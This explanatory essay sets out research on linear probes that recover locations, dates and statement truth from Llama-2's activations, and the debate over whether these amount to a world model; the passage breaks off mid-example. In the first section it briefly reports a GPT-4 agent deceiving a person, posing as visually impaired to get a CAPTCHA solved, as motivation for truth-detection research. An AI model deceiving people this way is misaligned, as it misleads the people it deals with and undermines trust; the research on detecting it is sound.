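# Linear representations of space, time and truth in Llama-2, and the dispute over world models

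## The two 2023 papers and how a linear probe works

A large language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next word in a text is. Along the way it produces many thousands of intermediate numbers, and researchers have long asked what those numbers encode. In October 2023, two papers gave a partial answer for Meta's Llama models, whose internals outsiders can inspect. Both reported that a weighted sum of the intermediate numbers recovers facts about the world: locations and dates in one paper, and whether short statements are true or false in the other. Researchers have argued since then about what this proves, particularly whether it shows that the program has a model of the world.

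The main claim of *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) is that the Llama-2 models learn linear representations of space and time. Wes Gurnee and the physicist Max Tegmark, both then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), used the names of places across the world, in the United States and in New York City, along with historical figures, artworks and news headlines. They posted the paper online in October 2023 and presented it as a poster in May 2024 at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine-learning conference.

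In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark claim that language models linearly represent whether a factual statement is true; the final version adds the condition "at sufficient scale". Tegmark was at MIT but Samuel Marks was at Northeastern University, so accounts that credit both 2023 papers solely to MIT researchers are mistaken. The paper first appeared as a poster at a NeurIPS 2023 workshop, then at the Conference on Language Modeling in 2024. The October 2023 version studied Llama-2's predecessor, LLaMA-13B, and Marks and Tegmark added Llama-2 later.

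Language models output falsehoods, sometimes because they lack the information and sometimes, apparently, despite having it. Marks and Tegmark cite a case that OpenAI documented in 2023, in which an agent running on its GPT-4 model got a person to solve a CAPTCHA by posing as someone with impaired vision. To help with such cases, the two researchers wanted a way to determine from a model's internal numbers whether it treats a statement as true. Their paper covers only simple declarative sentences, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", and leaves aside deception, opinions and answers to questions.

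### Tokens, layers and activations

Meta released Llama-2 in July 2023 in three sizes, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Meta published the parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model and record every intermediate result. The dispute began with Llama-2, though far stronger models now exist.

Llama-2 processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 32,000. A common word is usually one token, while the name of a small town may take four or five. The model first turns each token into a list of numbers: 4,096 of them in the smallest Llama-2, 5,120 in the middle one and 8,192 in the largest. The lists then pass through a stack of layers (32, 40 or 80, depending on the size). Each layer takes the current lists as input, computes something from them and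 adds the result back on:

list after the layer = list before the layer + the layer's output

This running sum is the residual stream. Layers also carry information from one token's list to another's, but only from earlier tokens to later ones. So the list for the last token of "New Orleans" can hold information about the whole name, unlike the list for "New". After the top layer, the model converts the latest token's list into a probability for each of the 32,000 tokens that might come next.

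An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes for one token at one layer. The largest Llama-2 has 80 layers, so each token has 80 activations, or about 655,000 numbers in all. The numbers are unlabeled, so a researcher looking for latitude must first decide which tokens and layers to examine. Gurnee and Tegmark used the activation at the last token of each name. Marks and Tegmark used the activation at the period that ends each statement, in layer 13 of the 40 in LLaMA-13B. They chose that token and layer based on experiments in which they swapped activations between prompts.

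### A probe with two weights

A linear probe is a weighted sum of the values in an activation, plus an offset, fitted on examples where the answer is known. Suppose that an activation had two numbers instead of thousands, and that fitting on a few hundred cities had produced this probe:

latitude = 10 × (first number) − 5 × (second number) + 20

The weights are 10 and −5, and the offset is 20. The test applies the probe to cities that were not used to fit it. The activations below are invented, but the latitudes are real, rounded to whole degrees.

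| City | Activation | Probe's estimate | True latitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki | (3.0, −0.8) | 54 | 60 |
| New Orleans | (1.5, 0.4) | 33 | 30 |
| Quito | (−0.8, 1.2) | 6 | 0 |

The usual score for such estimates is R², the share of a quantity's variance that a prediction accounts for. The probe's errors are 6, 3 and 6 degrees, and their squares add up to 81. Guessing the three cities' average latitude, 30, every time would give errors of 30, 0 and 30 degrees, with squares adding up to 1,800. R² is therefore 1 − 81/1,800, or about 0.96. Perfect estimates score 1, and guessing the mean scores 0. The score is negative when estimates are worse than guessing the mean, so a probe that swapped the latitudes of Helsinki and Quito would score −3.

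The weights can also be understood geometrically, which is why people speak of "directions". If each activation is plotted as a point, the weights (10, −5) form an arrow pointing in the direction in which estimated latitude rises fastest. Moving a point at right angles to the arrow, for example by (1, 2), changes the estimate by 10 − 10 = 0. The same arithmetic works for activations with 8,192 numbers, although they can't be drawn. Longitude has its own set of weights and therefore its own arrow. For truth, a function converts the weighted sum to a value between 0 and 1, and anything above one half counts as "true". The score is then the share of statements that the probe classifies correctly, and random guessing would score about half.

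Testing on held-out items matters more here than in most statistical work because each activation contains so many numbers. One of Marks and Tegmark's datasets has 354 statements about the meanings of Spanish words, and each statement's activation has 5,120 numbers. A probe with more weights than examples can normally reproduce any labels on the examples it was fitted on, even labels assigned by coin toss, so a perfect score on those examples is uninformative. Marks and Tegmark therefore fitted their probes on 80 percent of a dataset and tested them on the other 20 percent or on a different dataset.

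A held-out item can be too easy to predict if the training set contains a very similar one. An author's novels cluster in time, so a probe that has learned to use the author's name can date an unseen novel fairly well. To prevent this, Gurnee and Tegmark kept all works by one creator on the same side of the train-test split, and did the same with buildings in the same New York complex. A held-out group test is stricter: it leaves a whole country, continent or period out of the training set, then tests the probe on that group.

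Researchers use a weighted sum, even though a more flexible formula would often fit better, because a flexible probe may compute the answer itself. *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, an essay on the Othello research that preceded the two papers, describes a small-scale example using OthelloGPT, a network trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The researchers recorded its activations partway through many games and fitted 64 probes, one for each square, to recover what was on the board. The activations must carry some trace of the moves so far, and the moves determine the board, so a powerful enough probe could work out the position even if OthelloGPT had not. A weighted sum can do much less of this calculation, so its success is stronger evidence that the network worked out the position itself.

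### Decodable, used, and a model of the world

More of the credit is still not all of it. Imagine activations that contain nothing about north and south, only a set of country markers: one number is 1 for Finnish places and 0 for all others, another does the same for Ecuador, and so on. A probe can put a weight of about 60 on the Finnish marker and about 0 on the Ecuadorian one, and it will then give decent latitudes for Finnish and Ecuadorian towns that it was never fitted on. Latitude is linearly decodable from these activations. The latitudes themselves, though, came from the researcher's atlas by way of the fitted weights. (The held-out group test would expose this one. Without Finnish towns in the fitting, nothing would push the weight on the Finnish marker towards 60.)

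A property is "linearly decodable" if a linear probe predicts it well on new examples. It is a stronger claim that the model encodes the property along a direction and uses it. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2024) states the general idea that high-level concepts correspond to directions in a representation space. Most of the paper works out what this could mean exactly, and it gives two formal definitions, one for the words a model outputs and one for the contexts it takes in.

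A probe score can't show that the model uses a direction, since the direction may be a by-product that no later layer uses. The natural test is to intervene by changing an activation along the direction while the model runs, then check whether the output changes as expected. Marks and Tegmark built their paper partly around such experiments. Gurnee and Tegmark wrote that they had "barely scratched the surface" of how the model learns, recalls or uses its representations of space and time.

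The strongest claim is that the model has a world model, an internal structure that mirrors how some part of the world is arranged or behaves. Researchers disagree about how much such a structure must do to count as a world model. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) treats the definition as a hard problem and proposes one based on the process that generates a network's data. It requires a "homomorphic image" of that process, which is a simplified copy that preserves relations among the parts, much as a subway map preserves the order of stations but not the distances between them. A network's internal state contains a world model if some simple function, such as a linear one, maps the state onto that copy. To rule out trivial cases, the paper adds conditions for when the world model counts as learned, causal or emergent.

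Under this definition, a good linear probe provides much of the evidence needed to show that a model has a world model, because the literature on linear probing was a main inspiration for the definition. Considerably more evidence is needed if a world model must be something the model can reason with.

### From "literal world models" to "basic ingredients"

The abstract of the space and time paper exists in two versions that differ on just this point. In the October 2023 version, Gurnee and Tegmark asked whether language models learn superficial statistics or "a coherent model of the data generating process", which they equated with a world model. They concluded that their analysis "demonstrates" structured knowledge of space and time, and that this supports the view that language models learn "not merely superficial statistics, but literal world models".

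In the 2024 ICLR abstract, Gurnee and Tegmark changed the alternative to superficial statistics to "more coherent and grounded representations that reflect the real world". They now write that their results "suggest" their conclusions rather than demonstrate them, that further investigation is needed, and that the models "possess basic ingredients of a world model". The four sentences in between, which list the datasets and findings, are the same in both versions. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore withdrew the claim that the representations amount to a full world model, without giving a reason in the abstract.

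Marks and Tegmark also softened their claim slightly in the truth paper. They first concluded that they had "strong reason to believe" in a truth direction, and later that they had evidence for one. The change is smaller, but their claim had always been about the direction that encodes a single property, rather than about world models as such.

Gurnee, Marks and Tegmark hold that a model trained only on text develops organized internal representations of the world, and that probes work because these representations exist. Gurnee and Tegmark made the stronger claim that predicting the next token is enough to learn a literal map of the world, given a large enough model and enough data.

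Some critics accept that locations and dates are linearly decodable but deny that this requires a world model. Names of Finnish towns appear in text near "Finland", "Helsinki" and each other. Counting which words occur near each other will therefore place neighboring towns close together, and a probe can turn that closeness into coordinates. These critics argue that decoding a property doesn't show that the model has built a representation of it beyond such associations.

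Others ask what the supposed map can do, for instance whether the model can use it to work out which of two cities lies farther north. They reserve the term "world model" for something that supports this kind of inference. Gary Marcus wrote *muddles about models* in reply while the paper's first version was drawing well over a million views on X. He had "little doubt in the results" but objected that correlations are not causal, semantic models.

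## The case that Llama-2 holds a map and a timeline

Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether language models have world models in a literal sense, by trying to draw a map and a timeline from Llama-2's activations. Other researchers had tried to draw such maps from word embeddings and small language models, and one team had judged the geographic information in them to be limited. Compared with that work, Gurnee and Tegmark used about ten times as many labeled examples and models with about 100 times as many parameters.

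### Six lists of names

The raw material was about 187,000 names, titles and headlines in six datasets.

| Dataset | Entries | What the probe predicts | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 39,585 | latitude and longitude | Los Angeles, Caspian Sea |
| United States | 29,997 | latitude and longitude | Fenway Park, Riverside County |
| New York City | 19,838 | latitude and longitude | Borden Avenue Bridge |
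| Historical figures | 37,539 | year of death | Cleopatra, Carl Sagan |
| Art and entertainment | 31,321 | release date | Stephen King's *It* |
| Headlines | 28,389 | publication date | "Pilgrims, Fewer and Socially Distanced, Arrive in Mecca for Annual Hajj" |

The world places, which include towns, lakes, islands and buildings, come from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia. Gurnee and Tegmark dropped any place whose Wikipedia article had fewer than 5,000 views from 2018 to 2020, because Llama-2 might well have learned too little about it. They also removed most duplicate names from the American list (the country has 31 Washington Counties). For the timelines, they used songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020, *New York Times* headlines about current events from 2010 to 2020, and people who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000, limited to the 350 most famous per decade. They included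 the creator's name with each title because many songs and books have generic titles.

The makeup and wording of these lists affect the scores. English Wikipedia overrepresents the English-speaking world, and the United Kingdom has far more railway stations in the data than any other country. About a quarter of the world entries originally ended with a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". Gurnee and Tegmark changed these to forms like "Iowa's Dallas County" so that the last token would not be the name of a state. But "Iowa" still comes before the token they examined, so the text of those entries still includes the rough location.

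Apart from any clues in the name, Llama-2's input contains very little information about a place's location. This matters because a probe will find coordinates in almost anything that already contains them. Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, took the same file of world places and kept those in the ten countries at the top of the FIFA football ranking. They fed each place's data, including its coordinates with random noise added, to a small untrained neural network. A linear probe on the network's activations produced a rough world map. Llama-2 received only a name, so whatever a probe recovers about the Caspian Sea must come from clues in the name or from information stored in the model's parameters during training. Altmeyer and colleagues add that Llama-2's training text very probably contained coordinates. That may well be so, but the model would still have had to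 store them and retrieve them from the name alone.

### Fitting the probes

For each dataset and layer, Gurnee and Tegmark ran every name through the model, saved the activation at its last token, and stacked these activations as the rows of a table, A. For the world dataset and the largest Llama-2, A has 8,192 columns and about 31,700 rows, with a fifth of the places set aside for testing. A second table, Y, has a row for each place in A and two columns for its true latitude and longitude. (For the timelines, Y has one column.) The weights, W, form a table with 8,192 rows and two columns, so multiplying A by W estimates both coordinates for every place.

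They fitted the weights by ridge regression, which chooses the W that makes this quantity as small as possible:

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The double bars with the exponent mean "square every entry and add up the results". The left-hand term is therefore the total squared error of the estimates. The right-hand term adds up the squared weights and multiplies them by a number, λ, that sets how heavily large weights count against a solution. The best W has an exact formula:

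Ŵ = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

Here Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns exchanged, I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the exponent −1 denotes the matrix inverse. The formula has no offset, but subtracting the averages from A and Y first has the same effect as including one.

With one number per activation and one property to predict, the calculation is a single division. Suppose two training examples have activations 1 and 2 and true values 10 and 20. Then the weight is (1 × 10 + 2 × 20) / (1² + 2² + λ), or 50 / (5 + λ). If λ is 0, the weight is 10 and the fit is perfect. If λ is 5, the weight falls to 5 and the estimates are half the true values.

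Without the penalty, a probe with 8,192 weights tends to use large positive and negative weights that nearly cancel out, so it reproduces the quirks of the training names and fails on new ones. The penalty discourages such solutions, though it would make a probe with only one weight worse. Gurnee and Tegmark chose the penalty's strength, λ, by leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each training example from a probe fitted on all the others and keeps the λ with the smallest error. An algebraic shortcut avoids refitting the probe tens of thousands of times.

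### What the probes recovered

The table gives R² on test items for probes 60 percent of the way through the layers. The last column is for a nonlinear probe.

| Dataset | 7B | 13B | 70B | 70B, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| United States | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
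| Art and entertainment | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Headlines | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

An R² of 0.911 leaves 9 percent of the variance unexplained, so the typical error is about 30 percent (the square root of 0.089) of the spread of the places. For New York, the typical error is 80 percent of the spread, so the map of the city is very inaccurate. If the headlines were spread evenly over their eleven years, an R² of 0.746 would mean a typical error of about 1.6 years.

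In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) replicated the scores for the smallest model, Llama-2-7B, getting 0.87 for world places and 0.78 for historical figures. In one of his tests, half of the estimated locations were within about 760 kilometers of the true position, which is more than the width of Germany. For the historical figures, half of the estimates were within 95 years of the true year of death, over a range of nearly 2,800 years.

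In all three models, the scores rise smoothly through the first half of the layers and then level off. This fits earlier research on factual recall in language models, which found that the lower and middle layers retrieve information about a subject, typically at the last token of its name.

Scores also rise with model size, especially where small models do badly. On the New York data, the 70B model scores about 1.6 times as high as the 7B model. Gurnee and Tegmark suggest that large enough models could eventually form detailed spatial models of individual cities.

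Ruder argued in *Do LMs Represent Space and Time?*, drawing on earlier research, that a model need not be large to encode locations. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) tested this in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, using the same world dataset on much smaller models, including GPT-2, BERT and the Pythia family. Even the smallest produced a recognizable map, and scores rose consistently with size.

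Larger models have longer activations, which give the probe more weights to fit, so some of the improvement in their scores could be an artifact. Godey and colleagues tried to rule this out by joining each activation to a copy of itself, and the scores fell slightly. This is a weak check, because ridge regression on the doubled activations gives exactly the same fit as halving λ on the originals. Barenholtz ran a better check by compressing the activations of Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B to 300 numbers each. Llama-2 still scored higher, 0.86 to 0.74 for latitude and 0.87 to 0.78 for longitude, so the length of its activations doesn't explain its advantage.

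Godey and colleagues also found that errors are more uneven across countries in larger models, even though accuracy improves on every continent. Probes did better in countries that appear often in the training text, but a place's population made no difference.

### Prompts

A language model may store a place's location at the last token of its name because later text could depend on it. If so, asking about the location before giving the name should make little difference. Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by putting various texts in front of the names. Probe scores barely changed when the text asked "What is the latitude and longitude of" a place, or when it hinted that the place was in the United States or New York, which might have helped with ambiguous names such as City Hall.

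Writing the names in capitals lowered the scores, probably because it splits familiar names into unfamiliar tokens. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered them further, by an amount that surprised Gurnee and Tegmark. They describe the representations as "fairly robust" to prompting, and these lower scores make the word "fairly" necessary. The only change that clearly helped was adding a period to each headline and reading the activation there. The activation at a period apparently contains summary information about the sentence it ends, and Marks and Tegmark also looked for truth there.

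### Why nonlinear probes matter

Almost all earlier evidence for linear representations concerned yes-or-no properties or categories. Latitude and time are continuous, and a model would not necessarily represent them along straight lines. For example, if Llama-2 stored a place's distance from the equator in one number and its hemisphere in another, as +1 or −1, latitude would be the product of the two, which a weighted sum can only approximate.

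To look for such arrangements, Gurnee and Tegmark fitted a more flexible probe, a small neural network of the form

W₂ · ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

where x is the activation. The network computes 256 weighted sums of x, with weights W₁ and offsets b₁. The function ReLU replaces any negative result with zero, and W₂ and b₂ combine what is left into the final estimate. For the largest Llama-2 this probe has about 2.1 million weights, against 16,384 for the linear one, and it could easily handle the product of distance and hemisphere.

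The nonlinear probe performed about as well as the linear one. It scored 0.926 against the linear probe's 0.911 on the world dataset, did worse on New York, and was within 0.01 on the other four datasets. By contrast, in *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025), a nonlinear probe recovered coordinates more accurately than a linear one, and the linear probe did particularly badly on a model trained on shortest-path routes.

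Gurnee and Tegmark call the near-equal scores of linear and nonlinear probes strong evidence that Llama-2 represents space and time linearly, "or at the very least" that space and time are linearly decodable. Only the weaker claim follows. If the activations contained only country markers, as in the example of Finland and Ecuador, a nonlinear probe would score no better than a linear one, even though the model had no map.

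### A map or a list of countries

Gurnee and Tegmark raise this possibility themselves. They expect Llama-2 to have an "is in country X" feature for each country, with the features pointing in nearly perpendicular directions. A probe that weights each feature by its country's latitude would place every town at the center of its country.

Take activations with three numbers, one marker each for France, Kenya and Australia. Every French town has the activation (1, 0, 0), every Kenyan town (0, 1, 0) and every Australian town (0, 0, 1). The centers of the three countries lie at about 47, 0 and −25 degrees of latitude, so the probe is

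latitude = 47 × (France) + 0 × (Kenya) − 25 × (Australia)

| City | Activation | Probe's estimate | True latitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (1, 0, 0) | 47 | 49 |
| Marseille | (1, 0, 0) | 47 | 43 |
| Nairobi | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | −1 |
| Mombasa | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | −4 |
| Darwin | (0, 0, 1) | −25 | −12 |
| Sydney | (0, 0, 1) | −25 | −34 |

With longitude weights of 2, 38 and 134, the probe places both Paris and Marseille at 47° N, 2° E, in the middle of France and about 200 kilometers south of Paris. It also gives Darwin and Sydney the same location, though they are 22 degrees of latitude apart. Yet the squared errors in the table add up to only 287, compared with about 5,287 for guessing the mean, so R² is about 0.95.

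The real data show much the same pattern. Barenholtz scored a predictor that knows only which country each place is in and always answers with that country's average position. It reaches 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, better than the probes on the largest Llama-2. So a score of 0.911 isn't enough to show that there is a map. Ordering places well within a country would be better evidence, because country markers are useless there, but the probes do this poorly. In Llama-2-7B, the correlation between estimated and true position within countries was 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. These correlations are only slightly higher than country markers alone could produce.

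### Leaving out whole countries and centuries

To check for country markers, Gurnee and Tegmark held out one country at a time and tested their probes on it. They did the same with American states, New York boroughs, centuries of historical figures, decades of art and years of headlines.

They scored these tests by proximity error, the fraction of all predicted points that lie closer to a place's true position than the place's own predicted point does. If the probe outputs 1,000 points and 71 of them are closer to the real Paris than the point for Paris is, the proximity error for Paris is 0.071. A perfect prediction scores 0 and random ones average 0.5. The measure adjusts for how crowded a region is, so an error of 500 kilometers raises the score much more on the American East Coast, where many other places lie within that distance, than in Siberia.

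For the largest Llama-2, the average errors were as follows.

| Dataset | Group left out | Error with the group included | Error with the group left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| United States | state | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City | borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Art and entertainment | decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Headlines | year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

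The error for countries more than doubles but stays well below 0.5. For New York boroughs, the probe performs close to chance. Time estimates are much less affected, and leaving out a whole century barely changes them for people who died in it.

If Llama-2 held only country markers, the probes would do worse than this. In the three-country example without France, the ridge penalty sets the weight on the French marker to exactly zero, so Paris would land at 0° latitude and 0° longitude, in the Gulf of Guinea. With an offset in the formula, Paris would instead land near the average position of the training towns, as would the towns of any other country left out of training. The actual probes placed different missing countries in different positions. In Gurnee and Tegmark's plots, these countries were in roughly the right position relative to the rest of the map but in the wrong absolute position.

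They take this as weak evidence that Llama-2 has its own coordinates, which the probe extracts, and that the probe memorizes how to convert them into latitude and longitude. On this reading, the probe misplaces a left-out country because its conversion is slightly wrong in a region where it had no training examples.

They also concede that the test "does not fully rule out" on-off features, because the features might form a hierarchy that ignores national borders. Suppose the example also had a marker for Europe, and Finland, Germany and Italy were added to the training set. The centers of those three countries average about 53° N, 16° E, in western Poland. Even with France left out, the European marker would pull French towns towards that point. This would put Paris on the correct side of the map but in the wrong country, as in the plots. Markers for the Mediterranean or for French-speaking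 areas could bring it closer. Similarly, a marker for the Ottoman Empire or the Reformation would help to date people from a century left out of the probe's training data.

A larger gap in the probe's training data removes more of these overlapping groups. When Barenholtz left out whole continents, the probes on Llama-2-7B did worse than guessing the mean, with an R² of −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. When he left out each fifth of the historical figures in turn, by date of death, R² fell from 0.78 to 0.19. These tests are harsh, since a probe fitted without the Americas has almost no training examples at the longitudes it must predict. Still, probes should do better on a model with a single global coordinate system than on one with regional markers, and at this scale there is little sign that they had found such a system.

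### Leaving out kinds of place

A map also has to represent every type of place in the same way. Llama-2 might have one direction for the latitude of cities and another for the latitude of lakes, with the probe adding the two together. To check, Gurnee and Tegmark trained the probe without one type of entity at a time, such as natural landmarks, and then tested it on that type. They did this only for types that make up less than half of a dataset, so they never left out towns or songs.

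In the largest model, the proximity error on the world dataset rose from 0.113 to 0.147, and for historical figures it stayed at 0.149. The main exception was art and entertainment, where it rose from 0.159 to 0.271. The probe still put the left-out works in roughly the right order, which suggests it dated a whole category too early or too late. Such misdating is unsurprising because films, songs and books are unevenly spread over the decades.

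This is good evidence that Llama-2 handles the locations of cities and lakes in a common format, but not that the format is a map. A marker for Finland that is active for both Helsinki and Lake Saimaa would pass the test as easily as a latitude direction.

### Probes with far fewer weights

The linear probe has thousands of weights per coordinate, more than enough to memorize a position for every country. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore tried probes with 100 to 1,000 times fewer weights. They used principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which a set of activations varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. The analysis does not use coordinates or dates. They then fitted a probe on only the first few of these components.

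Rank correlation, which compares only the order of the estimates with the true order, rose quickly as Gurnee and Tegmark added components, but R² rose much more slowly. For example, if the estimated latitudes of Quito, New Orleans and Helsinki are 10, 11 and 12 degrees, and the true ones are 0, 30 and 60, the estimates are in perfect order but have an R² of −0.54. They see this gap as further evidence of an explicit representation. They argue that space and time account for enough of the variation to show up in the top dozen components, and that the probe needs the remaining weights to convert the model's coordinates into degrees or years. More than a few components are necessary because the first several mostly separate types of entity, such as towns from buildings.

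The results from probes limited to the top dozen principal components may be the best argument that Llama-2 holds more than a flat list of country markers. The world dataset covers more than 200 countries and territories. A probe with a dozen weights per coordinate can't assign each of them a separate latitude, so if it puts them in roughly the right order, the activations must already arrange them that way. If the markers were unrelated and equally strong, their variation would also be spread over some 200 directions, and the top dozen components would capture little of it.

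But this argument doesn't rule out regional markers. A dozen regions fit into a dozen components, account for much of the variation and put most places in the right order from north to south. Smaller components would then add the details within each region. This arrangement would also produce a rank correlation that rises quickly and an R² that rises more slowly.

### The mesh conjecture

Gurnee and Tegmark's own view is close to this picture. They conjecture that the natural form of the structure is a "discretized hierarchical mesh", a set of reference points at several levels of detail. The model would represent each place as a weighted combination of the nearest points at each level.

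At one level of such a mesh, Paris and Marseille might be reference points. Lyon could then be 45 percent Paris and 55 percent Marseille, which gives 45.8° N, 4.0° E. The real Lyon is at 45.8° N, 4.8° E. The mesh would be a map because it has intermediate values, whereas a country marker gives all three cities the same value. But if each place used only one point per level, the mesh would only be a set of nested markers for continent, country and province. The conjecture and the worry therefore differ in degree, and the experiments with left-out groups don't establish where Llama-2 lies between them.

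Gurnee and Tegmark also assert that the model "can and does" use this coordinate system to represent absolute position, by combining the reference points as a linear probe would. Their evidence that Llama-2 uses such features at all comes from individual neurons that respond to location or date. They expect larger models to have more reference points and finer levels (down to neighborhoods), and to place each name more accurately.

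Tests of newer models fit the idea that coarse geographic levels come first. In *GPSBench (2026)*, models matching coordinates to places got the country right about 80 percent of the time, the province about half the time and the city less than 10 percent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better, with 97 percent for countries and 23 percent for cities, but the gap between the levels was just as clear.

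Another candidate besides the mesh is a structure made of waves, which Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) derived in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. In this structure, each principal component rises and falls smoothly along the timeline or across the map. A probe adds up the waves, and every shorter wave makes the estimate more precise, so accuracy would again improve gradually as components are added.

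Gurnee and Tegmark propose extracting Llama-2's own coordinates, rather than fitting latitude and longitude, to find out which structure the model has. This could perhaps be done with sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They also suggest examining copies of a model saved during training to see whether separate "is in place X" features come together into a coherent geometry at some point or gradually. Another difficulty is that the datasets include many places and people the model has never learned about, which makes any structure it has for the rest harder to detect.

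## The case that Llama-2 has a direction for truth

Llama-2 could store a latitude for each city name and look it up, but no model could store whether every possible statement is true. Truth depends on the whole sentence, so "The city of Chicago is in Canada" is false because of how its two names relate. If a probe can recover truth from an activation, the model has probably already combined the parts of the sentence, unless some simpler property of the text correlates with truth.

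Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained probes to classify statements as true or false, but Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that these probes failed on statements containing the word "not". The probes had probably detected a simpler property that accompanied truth in their training examples. Marks and Tegmark designed their datasets to expose this kind of failure.

### The statements

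They use "truth" to mean factuality. The statement that Paris is in Egypt is false even if the model made it because a prompt asked for a wrong answer. In the datasets they built themselves, they included only simple, unambiguous and uncontroversial statements.

| Dataset | Statements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 1,496 | The city of Baghdad is in China (false) |
| Spanish translations | 354 | The Spanish word "imaginar" means "to imagine" (true) |
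| Larger than | 1,980 | Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four (true) |
| Smaller than | 1,980 | Eighty-one is smaller than fifty-four (false) |
| Negated cities | 1,496 | The city of Beijing is not in China (false) |
| Negated translations | 354 | The Spanish word "nariz" does not mean "giraffe" (true) |
| City statements joined by "and" | 1,500 | It is the case both that Baghdad is in China and that Denver is in the United States (false) |
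| City statements joined by "or" | 1,500 | the same with "either ... or" (true) |

Marks and Tegmark built the datasets to remove clues to which statements are true. Each city appears once with its true country and once with a false one, and they drew the false countries in proportion to how often each country appears in the true statements. Otherwise a statement ending in "China" would likely be true, because China has many large cities. Marks, who speaks Spanish, checked the translations by hand and deleted words with more than one good translation. In the "and" dataset, each half of a statement is true with probability 1/√2, or about 71 percent, so that both halves are true half the time.

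They also adapted three messier collections by other researchers as harder tests: 1,200 claims about companies, 4,450 miscellaneous claims generated by GPT-3, and 31,960 statements of fact about people, places and things. Some of the labels are doubtful. For example, the claim that tomatoes "are not actually a vegetable" is labelled true.

The last dataset, "likely", consists of 10,000 passages generated by LLaMA-13B rather than factual statements. Each passage ends in either the model's most probable next token or its hundredth most probable. A probe fitted on these passages learns to detect how probable text is, not whether it is true.

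### Chicago and Toronto

Marks and Tegmark chose to probe the period based on activation patching experiments, in which they copied an activation from one run of the model into another. Their prompt listed a few statements labeled TRUE or FALSE and ended with "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". A second prompt replaced Chicago with Toronto, which makes the last statement true.

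They ran the model on the Toronto prompt and saved the activation of every token at every layer. Then they ran it on the Chicago prompt, but at one token and one layer they overwrote the activation with the saved one and let the model compute the rest as usual. The measure of the effect was

log P(TRUE) − log P(FALSE)

where P is the probability that the model assigns to each word as the next one. Suppose that Llama-2 normally gives FALSE 80 percent and TRUE 10 percent after the Chicago prompt. The measure is then about −2.1, and a swap that makes the two words equally probable raises it to 0. Repeating the swap at every token and layer shows where the difference between the true and the false statement makes itself felt. Tokens before the city's name can't matter, since their activations are identical in both runs.

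Swaps at the city's name had a large effect in the lower layers, which is unsurprising because they amount to changing the word. Swaps at the end of the prompt also had a large effect in the upper layers, where the model is about to output its answer. The informative effect came from swapping a group of activations in between, around the period that ends the statement. In *MURANO*, Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) repeated some of the experiments on Llama-2-13B and located this group at two token positions and layers 8 to 14.

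The period is the same in both prompts, so any difference in its activation must come from earlier tokens. As with Gurnee and Tegmark's headlines, the period seems to hold a summary of the sentence. The 7B and 13B models showed this pattern for both cities and translations, but the 70B model showed it only for cities. Later work, including *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), has mostly studied the final token.

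Patching replaces thousands of numbers at once. A researcher can use it to find where to look, but the activation copied from the Toronto run may encode "Toronto" or "goes with Canada" as well as "true".

### Pictures that line up and pictures that don't

Marks and Tegmark next plotted the activations at the period along their top two principal components. True and false statements formed visibly separate clusters in each of the simple datasets, even though the method didn't use the labels. In LLaMA-13B, a linear probe could barely separate true statements from false ones after they removed the top few components.

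Truth appears in the top components partly because of how the datasets were built. Statements made from one template differ in little besides the names and the truth value, so few other features could dominate those components. In some of the less uniform datasets, the top components captured variation in sentence structure instead.

True and false statements aren't separated in the early layers. The separation appears quickly a little before the middle of the model, and later for statements joined by "and", which fits the idea that the model has to compute whether a statement is true.

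A single truth direction would also have to be the same across datasets, and the visualizations give mixed evidence for this. In the 13B models, true and false statements separate clearly in both the cities and negated cities datasets, but along roughly perpendicular axes. For "larger" and "smaller" statements, the direction that leads from false to true in one dataset leads from true to false in the other. In the 70B model, the directions for "larger" and "smaller" line up.

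In the October 2023 version, Marks and Tegmark considered three explanations. The model might have no truth direction, only features that each happen to correlate with truth in some dataset, such as the size of a number or the association between a city and a country. It might have several truth directions, such as one for comparisons and another for negated statements. Or it might have one truth direction alongside other features that correlate positively with truth in one dataset and negatively in another. They favored this last explanation, which they called "misalignment from correlational inconsistency".

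A simplified example with two-number activations shows how perpendicular axes can arise. Each activation is the sum of two contributions. A true statement contributes (1, 1) and a false one (−1, −1). A strong association between the city and the country contributes (−1, 1), and a weak one (1, −1).

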